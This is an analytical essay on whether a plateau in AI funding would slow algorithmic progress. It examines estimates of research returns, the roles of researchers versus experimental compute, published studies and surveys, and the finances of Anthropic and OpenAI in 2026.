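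In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used American survey data on scientists' wages to study the effects of increases in government research spending. He found that much of the extra money went into higher pay for people already in the field, because the number of scientists and engineers responds slowly to demand. Goolsbee concluded that studies which ignored this overstated the effect of research funding by 30% to 50%. The higher wages also raised costs for firms that received no government money, which crowded out some of their research.

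Goolsbee's finding applies only partly to AI, because salaries made up most of the research spending he studied, whereas AI labs spend most of their research money on computing power. A rise in pay therefore absorbs a smaller share of an AI lab's research budget. But the supply of chips is also slow to respond to demand, as rental prices in 2026 suggest, so some of the spending on computing power may also raise prices instead of buying more of it.

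Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI investment and automation affect the economy, assumes that research labour grows much more slowly than spending. Its elasticity of about 0.35 means that 1% more spending brings about 0.35% more research labour. Doubling spending therefore adds about 27% to research labour, and tripling it adds about 47%.

One lab can do much better than that, as Anthropic has, because it can hire from its rivals. The low elasticity is more plausible for the industry as a whole, and for periods too short to train many new people. Over a decade, the response should be larger because high pay would draw in students and engineers from other fields.

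If the elasticity of research labour with respect to spending is near 0.35, tripling spending every year would increase research labour by only about 47% a year, with the rest of the extra money going to higher pay. A funding plateau would therefore remove that 47% annual growth in research labour, rather than a yearly tripling.

### How fast research effort has grown

Weighting the growth of staff and computing power by their budget shares gives a single growth rate for research effort. Suppose research staff account for 20% of the budget and grow 1.5- to 2-fold a year, the range that job postings and headcounts suggested, while R&D compute makes up the other 80% and grows 3- to 4-fold. Research effort then grows 2.6- to 3.5-fold a year.

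Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold growth for both staff and experimental compute, which implies 3-fold growth in research effort. Their staff figure is probably too high, since it comes from total headcounts. But staff have a 20% weight in research effort, so cutting staff growth from 3-fold to 1.5-fold lowers the growth of research effort only from 3-fold to 2.6-fold.

The growth of R&D compute matters far more, but the public data on it are poor because most spending figures combine research with serving customers. If research compute only doubled each year because most new chips went to serving customers, research effort would grow less than 2-fold, even if total compute spending grew 4-fold. AI agents, by contrast, make research effort grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues leave agents out of their estimate because the share of the budget spent on them is unknown and probably still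 small, but they note that the recent surge in agents at OpenAI implies much faster growth in research effort now.

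## How much algorithmic progress does more research effort bring?

Research effort at the leading labs has probably grown about 3-fold a year, and the most widely used estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has also grown about 3-fold a year. If both are right, each doubling of effort has come with one doubling of efficiency. Published estimates of the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort, called the returns to research (r), mostly lie between 0.8 and 4. They differ largely because nobody knows how fast efficiency has grown, and they don't show whether the extra effort caused the gains.

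### The law of motion

Economists call Jones's equation linking research effort to progress a law of motion, because it describes how a stock of knowledge changes over time. Written for the growth rate of efficiency, with a constant θ that sets the scale, it reads

$$g_A = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up discovery by only 41%. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output, but a second research team that arrives at the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing.

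The exponent β measures how quickly returns diminish. If β is 1, the same effort brings half the percentage gain each time efficiency doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

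In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is 0 and λ is 1, so a funding plateau would stop progress from speeding up but would not slow it down. Most evidence from outside AI is against these values. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) summarises two reviews of this evidence, which find fairly strong diminishing returns to adding effort at one time and weak diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas.

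The returns to research, r = λ/β, equal g_A/g_R only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. To see why, take logarithms of both sides, so that the factors add, and ask how each term changes over time. The constant drops out, and the change in a logarithm is a growth rate, which leaves

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

With steady growth the left side is zero, so βg_A = λg_R and r = g_A/g_R.

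Cunningham and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which efficiency and effort both triple every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If effort still tripled but efficiency grew 10-fold each year, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. If efficiency only doubled, r would be about 0.6.

The equation for the change in g_A also applies when growth is not steady. If efficiency is growing faster than the growth in effort can sustain, βg_A exceeds λg_R, and the growth rate of efficiency falls until the two are equal. How quickly it falls depends on λ and β separately, so it can't be calculated from r alone. Suppose efficiency triples every year in two fields where r is 1, but λ and β both equal 1 in the first field and 0.4 in the second. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls within a year by just over half in the first field and by about 30% in the second.

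### How fast has efficiency grown?

The figure of about 3-fold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year. Later estimates cover other stages of training, or the cost of running a trained model.

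| What researchers measured | Yearly efficiency gain | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× | Ho and colleagues |
| Image classification, 2012–2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| All stages of training | 3.5× | 2–37× | Whitfill and colleagues |
| All stages of training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining at the scale of the largest models | 2.2–2.5× | n/a | Gundlach and colleagues |
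| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5× | n/a | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | Gundlach and other colleagues |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate progress despite this. One is to pick a level of performance and track the least computing power that any model needed to reach it. Usually only a few models qualify, and some of the resulting trend lines imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model to performance, computing power and release dates together. Ho's 2024 study did this, but assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that true growth could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.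 Ho accepts that this is a serious problem.

Epoch AI's higher guess of 10-fold a year includes post-training, the later stage in which labs teach a model to reason and follow instructions. There is very little public data on how much computing power that stage takes. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would also have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

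Better training data could explain part of such a gain. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so these savings depend partly on growth in computing power. A more direct comparison gives a lower rate, 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

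The lowest figure for r comes from counting only the gains that do not depend on scale. Tadepalli calculates that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that changes that work better in bigger models contributed a factor of 2,700. That leaves a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year. If only those remaining gains were credited to research, r would be close to 0.1.

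### Published estimates of the returns

Most estimates of r use data from a single field of software, and some fields resemble the work of an AI lab more closely than others. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is among the few papers that study language models. Tadepalli lists its figures alongside several others.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Range | Source |
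|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
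| Computer vision | Research inputs | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Research inputs | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, several measures | Staff at leading labs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Several software fields | Research inputs | n/a | 1–4 | Forethought |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured effort by tests completed per day. They looked for the exponents that made this history most probable. Their model allowed for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

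The best fit was a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests therefore sped up discovery by about 31%. Each doubling of efficiency cut the percentage gain from a given amount of testing by about 28%.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its testing growth of 23% a year gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut works only when growth is steady, but with the fitted exponents, the law of motion implies that Stockfish's rate of progress was slowing by something like 15% a year. The program was still improving faster than its growth in testing could sustain, because early gains were easier.

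The other four estimates by Erdil and colleagues are much weaker. For each field, they had only a single average growth rate for efficiency and a count of the people publishing on the subject. They used that one observation to narrow a very wide starting range for r, from about 0.03 to 37. The high figure for logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, depends on a particularly rough input. It combines a study's statement that software had mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess than on these fields.

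The chess estimate has the drawback of not coming from AI research. Improving a chess program by testing thousands of small changes may resemble some of the work in an AI lab, such as speeding up code, but it has little in common with designing a new way to train models. The estimates also refer to different kinds of efficiency. For chess, it is the computing power the program needs while playing, for computer vision the computing power needed for training, and for reinforcement learning the amount of practice a system needs.

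Tadepalli's estimate uses the most recent data on AI itself. He averages four rates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models, to get 0.92 log points (2.5-fold) a year. Dividing this by growth in lab staff of 0.86 log points (about 2.4-fold) gives an r of 1.07. Leaving out the 9% figure derived from Gundlach and colleagues would raise r to about 1.26, and using Epoch AI's 10-fold guess for efficiency would raise it to about 2.7. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined. His main question, though, is whether AI could speed up its own development, for which an r of 1 is an important threshold.

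### Chips and the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on diminishing returns. It found that Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A rough calculation suggests that the returns to research were nonetheless high. The number of researchers grew by about 0.07 log points a year over a little more than four decades, while chip density doubled every two years, or grew by 0.35 log points a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5, higher than any central estimate for AI.

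Both things can be true because chip density grew by a factor of about two million over that time, far more than the 18-fold increase in researchers. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2, so each doubling of density made researchers only about 13% less productive at achieving the next percentage gain.

The American economy as a whole is at the other extreme. Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32 for its total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. If λ is again 1, β is about 3.1, so each doubling of productivity cuts the percentage gain from a given research staff by almost 90%.

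AI seems to fall between the two, but the comparison is loose. Chip research draws on materials science, optics and many other fields, and the count of researchers depends on how many of them one includes. Erdil and colleagues note that critics have argued the results for Moore's law in particular would change under other reasonable choices. Still, both cases have a β above zero. In both, steady progress has gone together with a growing research effort, which is why a plateau threatens progress.

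### What counts as effort?

The choice of effort measure can change r as much as the choice of efficiency measure. The table keeps Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year and changes only the measure of effort. He reports three of the growth rates, and the range for research staff is the rough estimate from job postings and headcounts.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
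|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.2× | 4.4 |
| Research staff at the fastest-growing labs | 1.5–2× | 1.3–2.3 |
| All staff at leading labs | 2.4× | 1.07 |
| Lab staff and experimental compute, weighted by spending | 3.2× | 0.8 |

Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow group in a young field often grows much faster than the field around it, so narrow measures of effort tend to produce lower estimates of r than broad ones.

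Measuring effort by headcount also assumes that every researcher is equally productive. If labs hired the best candidates first, the thousandth researcher adds less than the hundredth did, and effective research effort has grown more slowly than headcount. Correcting for this would raise the estimate of r.

A measure of research effort that includes computing power for experiments fits the law of motion best, since labs spend most of their research money on that computing power. If effort measured this way has grown 2.6- to 3.5-fold a year, r is between about 0.7 and 1 using Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth, and between about 1.8 and 2.4 using Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold a year. A reasonable summary of the evidence on AI is therefore that r lies between 0.7 and 2.4, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how fast efficiency has grown.

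Even this range assumes that growth has been steady. Cunningham and colleagues think this is a reasonable benchmark for the past, because algorithmic progress has looked fairly smooth. But lab staff began to grow much faster in 2023, and a larger research effort takes time to improve efficiency. Dividing today's efficiency growth by today's hiring growth would then give too low an estimate, the reverse of the error in the chess data. Tadepalli also compares growth over different periods. His staff growth figure starts in late 2022, while his main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025 and his other three efficiency figures go back to 2012.

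### Did the effort cause the progress?

Dividing one growth rate by another gives a number whether or not the two are related. Erdil and colleagues showed how serious this problem is by going back to the data on American productivity. They had annual figures for productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, a much longer record than exists for AI. When they fitted the law of motion to these data, they got an r of 0.25, close to the original estimate. But a version in which research had no effect on productivity (λ = 0) fitted almost as well. If research really had no effect, a gap in fit at least this large would still arise by chance about 13% of the time.

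λ and β are hard to tell apart because productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974. Separating them requires years in which research effort grew quickly and productivity did not, or the reverse. There are so few such years that the 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes the growing number of researchers drove American productivity must believe it for reasons other than these data.

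The evidence that effort matters is better in chess, where the two series moved together less closely. A model that left out testing fitted the data significantly worse (p = 0.004) and predicted the last fifth of the data slightly worse. But developers may have run more tests when the program looked promising, in which case progress caused some of the effort.

AI data are closer to the American case. Budgets, staff and efficiency have all risen roughly exponentially, and a regression on two smooth exponential curves can recover only the ratio of their growth rates. Evidence of causation has to come from elsewhere. Researchers design the new methods and test them on computing power that the labs pay for, so it would be strange if λ were exactly zero. But λ could be much smaller than 1, and the ratio r would look the same as long as β were small too.

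If the correlation is mostly not causal, the effects of a plateau depend on what explains the correlation. Progress may have attracted the money, as better models brought in customers and investors and labs hired because they could afford to. In that case, slower hiring would do little harm to research, and a funding plateau might result from progress that was already disappointing.

Another possibility is that growing computing power lifted both. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, software progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing, while a freeze in the number of researchers would matter little. The argument that a funding plateau would slow algorithmic progress would still hold, but because of limits on computing power rather than on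 the number of researchers.

Ideas could also come from universities or neighbouring fields at a pace that does not depend on what the labs spend. A funding plateau would not affect software progress only if this were true and β were zero. If improvements get harder to find and extra effort does not help, progress slows even while funding keeps growing.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make the role of computing power more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme model in which capabilities C depend on training compute T as follows:

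$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms help here only if there is enough training compute (T) to exploit them. While T grows, a researcher who measures efficiency as capabilities (C) divided by T sees steady algorithmic progress. Once T stops growing, C stays at T², however good the algorithms become. A researcher could not predict this limit from estimates of r based on the years when T was growing.

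Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Labs may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models. A lab with a fixed amount of computing power would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups with little hardware already do. We cannot tell from past data how successful that search would be, because no leading lab has yet had to rely on it.

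Better evidence would need a change in research effort unrelated to how well research was going. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in the chess data and found nothing convincing. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way forward. A funding plateau could serve as a kind of natural experiment, since effort would level off after years of rapid growth. It would be more informative if funding ran short for outside reasons, such as higher interest rates, than if investors withdrew because the models had stopped improving.

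### Steps that have to happen in sequence

When λ is 1, the law of motion implies that a thousand people working for a year achieve as much as a hundred people working for ten years. When λ is below 1, the larger team achieves less, but a lab can still reach any speed by adding enough people. Trammell argues that this is implausible. If every engineer in the world joined a robot factory, its productivity would not double within ten minutes, because someone has to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, usually several times.

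Some steps in AI research also have to happen one after another. A training run is partly a chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. With more chips, a lab can do more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips make each run finish sooner. An experiment that depends on a three-month run has to wait three months, however many researchers are available. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from each other's results and avoid testing the same idea twice, which gets harder when there are more of them.

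Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the model. Useful research effort is either the people and machines available or the amount that a field can put to work at once with its current tools, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise this second limit. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example, and accurate simulators that let engineers test several designs at once would be another.

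Trammell thinks most fields have historically run short of research inputs before reaching the ceiling. If that is also true of AI labs, past estimates of r are still a usable guide to what happens when effort grows more slowly than before. They are a worse guide to a sudden surge in effort, for instance from millions of AI researchers, because nobody has observed how progress responds to growth on that scale. If labs have instead been close to the ceiling already, some of their recent hiring added little, and a pause in hiring would slow progress less than r suggests.

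The ceiling also limits how far a lab could catch up after a plateau. If funding returned after three years of tight funding, the lab could hire the researchers it had gone without, but it could not fit three years of successive experiments into one.

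## Do researchers or computing power for experiments limit progress more?

During a funding plateau, a lab could stop buying chips and still keep every researcher. But if computing power for experiments is the main limit, keeping the researchers would not keep progress going, because they would have no additional chips to run experiments on. Growth in computing power seems to have accounted for about three quarters of the recent growth in OpenAI's research effort, and hiring for the rest. It is much less clear how far extra researchers could make up for missing chips.

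### How easily people can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ percent. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research effort no matter how much of the other the lab adds.

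The usual formula is

$$R = \left[s K^{\rho} + (1-s) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where K is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers, both relative to today's level. The weight s is the percentage by which research effort rises today if computing power rises 1%. The table sets s at two thirds.

| σ | Effort if computing power halves and staff stay the same | Staff needed to restore the old effort | Effort with ten times the staff and the same computing power |
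|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65× | 2.5× | 3.0× |
| 1 | 0.63× | 4× | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 0.60× | no number is enough | 1.4× |
| 0 | 0.50× | no number is enough | 1.0× |

If σ is 2, a lab that loses half its experimental compute can restore its old research effort with 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would leave effort 25% below its old level. But before the lab hires anyone, losing half the compute reduces research effort by a similar amount in both cases, 35% to 40%. σ matters most when one input becomes far more abundant than the other.

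### What each input contributed at OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill estimated the weight of computing power from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Computing power was 59% of that total. Its share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include those employees' shares in the company, and use a broader measure of R&D. They averaged the two figures to get a weight of 0.67 for computing power, which leaves about 0.33 for researchers.

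They estimate that compute spending at OpenAI grew by about 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.87 log points of growth in research effort from computing power and 0.28 from hiring. Growth in computing power alone would therefore have increased research effort 2.4-fold a year, compared with 1.3-fold for hiring alone. Hiring's contribution would be even smaller if research staff grew more slowly than total staff, as job postings suggest.

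These proportions depend on the weight given to labour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guessed that AI research would go about twice as fast once AI tools made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive, which implies a weight of about 0.55. With Ho and Whitfill's weight, researchers would have to become 8 times as productive to double the speed. Even with the higher weight, computing power would account for slightly more than half of the growth in OpenAI's research effort.

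These weights limit how much hiring people could raise research effort during a plateau, whatever the value of σ. Suppose a lab's computing power stays flat for three years while its research staff keeps growing 1.5-fold a year. With a weight of one third for researchers, research effort rises 31% if σ is 0.5 and 64% if σ is 2. At OpenAI's earlier pace, research effort would have risen about 30-fold over three years. Easy substitution would help a lab far more if AI systems could supply research labour, because their number could grow much faster than a human workforce.

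Whitfill and colleagues found something similar when they added human labour to their forecasting model. If growth in computing power halved but hiring continued at the same pace, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% if hiring slowed too.

### Evidence from prices

To estimate σ itself, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how labs responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers. Their data are 27 yearly observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, of which 11 come from DeepMind. They assume that each lab chose the cheapest mix of people and machines for the research it wanted to do, which leads to the equation

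$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{p_L}{p_K}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where p_L is a researcher's pay and p_K is the price of a unit of computing power. The slope of a line fitted to the data is an estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, which means that people and chips replace each other easily. At that value, if computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a lab uses six times as much of it per researcher and spends three times as much on it per dollar of pay.

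But useful experiments may have to grow along with the models, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run, x is 1,000. In this version, the price of an experiment rises faster than researchers' pay, because training runs grow faster than chips get cheaper. Labs still shifted their spending towards computing power, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra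 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

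They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the case for easy substitution depends on the method and data used. Calculating compute prices differently takes the estimate below 1, and with data since 2020 it is within one standard error of 1. There is also reason to doubt the simpler version, because taking account of the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

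The near-frontier estimates are steadier, but they depend on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Because this ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed over time. The level of the ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, but an error of the same factor every year would not affect the estimates of σ.

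Both versions have other weaknesses. The staff counts come from PitchBook, whose figures for OpenAI have run well above press reports since 2023. Much of the pay data comes from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. Better research tools might also raise both researchers' pay and the amount of computing power each uses, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore call for caution and do not choose between the two versions.

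People who build economic models of AI research have to pick a value anyway. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for the related question of how well one research task can replace another. He took the 0.61 from another model, so it adds no new evidence about experiments.

### Researchers' own estimates

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Labour would rise 900-fold, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual pace. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for machines.

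They thought progress might go 2 to 20 times as fast. If σ were 1 and labour's weight were one third, a 900-fold increase in labour would speed up research about 10-fold, ignoring duplicated work, so their range is compatible with Ho and Whitfill's estimate. Their range fits less well with a σ near zero, which would allow almost no speed-up.

The interviewees disagreed largely about how much smaller experiments would help. The most cautious researcher thought that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would save only 5%, and expected ten years of progress to take four or five years. The most optimistic expected a 10-fold gain from smaller experiments, and 60 years of progress in three years. Small tests already take longer to code than to run, so more labour would allow many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement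 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

The interviewers found these five people through their own professional networks and asked them about a scenario that is almost the reverse of a plateau, in which labour increases sharply while computing power keeps growing. The answers suggest that labour alone brings modest returns, but they don't show how much progress a lab would lose if its number of chips stopped growing.

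In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have mattered most. They thought halving researcher effort would have been among the changes that mattered least, though they judged every input important.

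That comparison favours computing power partly because the question involves a larger cut to computing power than to researcher effort. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a dollar buys about 14 times as much computing power after a decade. At half that rate of improvement in log points, it buys only 3.7 times as much, which is nearly three quarters less. Halving researcher effort removes only half of it. Many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

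How much a shortage of computing power limits researchers may also depend on what they work on. In an older CSET survey, the researchers who used the most computing power worried most that a lack of it would limit their contributions. Leading labs employ many people whose work uses a lot of computing power.

### Can labs do more with the chips they have?

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the strongest case against a hard limit. He begins with economists' estimates of how well workers can replace machinery, mostly from outside AI. These imply a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87, and one well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ is below 1, research with today's computing power has a maximum speed, however many researchers a lab adds. Davidson calculates this maximum with equal weights for people and chips.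 It is much lower if computing power gets the two-thirds weight from OpenAI's budget.

| σ | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, computing power weighted two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 6× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

Davidson thinks that a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, so σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This is his judgement of what an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do, informed by talks with AI researchers. The interviewees who expected a 2-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour might not share it. His range for σ also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, a σ of 0.83 limits the speed-up to less than 10-fold.

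His other arguments rely less on intuition. In the economic studies, the ratio of workers to machinery varied only about 2-fold, so they are a poor guide to thousandfold changes. They also count workers without adjusting for how good they are. In another survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. σ also tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. An AI lab short of chips could likewise shift to work that needs fewer of them, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early or building software around existing models.

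Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment requires. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic would reply that useful tests have to be close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency gains do not let a lab run more tests of that size. Davidson answers that over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

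That answer applies less to a single lab than to the world, because leading labs' share of the world's chips has grown. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, while Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year for all AI chips. If OpenAI's largest training runs also grew about 4-fold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments it could run stayed roughly constant.

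A plateau would change this comparison, because the largest training runs would probably stop growing too. A lab that held its biggest runs at a fixed size could run as many near-frontier experiments each year as before, and more as chips became cheaper. So if the number of near-frontier experiments is what limits progress, a plateau could slow the search for new methods less than the low estimate of σ suggests. But a lab that kept its runs at a fixed size would miss any gains that appear only in bigger models, and if it increased their size to keep up with a better-funded rival, it could run fewer experiments.

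Labs with few chips already have a strong reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Epoch AI doubts in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that such labs can use better algorithms alone to keep up with rivals that have far more computing power, because those rivals can use the same methods. But this doubt is about catching up with competitors, which no lab would have to do in an industry-wide plateau. DeepSeek's methods show that a lab short of chips can still make useful discoveries, though nobody knows how many more it would have made with OpenAI's computing power.

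More computing power does not always help, either. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent faster Nvidia chips for eight research tasks, with three attempts at each. An automated reviewer's average score for the results fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that the agent was limited by poor experimental design. Computing power is more likely to limit a team that already designs good experiments.

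### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they produce. Random assignment would avoid a problem in the existing data, where labs give the most chips to the projects and people they expect to do best. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would slow research less. Their third suggestion is to use controlled experiments to separate the gains from better data from those due to better algorithms.

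*TasteVal* (2026) partly addresses this question by measuring how much computing power a good choice of experiments saves. At least two human experts attempt each task with the same computing power and time as an AI model, and a separate coding agent carries out the experiments they propose. The same method could measure how much skilled people can achieve with a fixed supply of chips, at least on tasks small enough for a benchmark.

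Labs could provide much of the missing evidence without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on experimental compute in each research area over time, and to count researchers and engineers separately in their staff figures. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale is harder because it takes a training run that only a few companies can afford.

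## Would a funding plateau hold back hiring as well as hardware?

Labs pay for researchers mostly out of revenue and share sales, while lenders now finance much of the hardware. A plateau could therefore affect hiring and hardware at different times. If lenders became cautious, data centre construction would slow but hiring could continue. If revenue stalled instead, labs would still owe rent on the chips they had contracted for, and staff would be one of the few large costs they could cut quickly.

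A funding plateau would probably end most growth in research hiring at labs that depend on outside investors. Labs with large revenue or reserves could keep hiring for several years. But on a flat budget, each new researcher would leave less money for chips, so total research effort would grow very little.

### Who pays for research now

Customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's spending and about half of OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), and its operating loss was larger than its revenue (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

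| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
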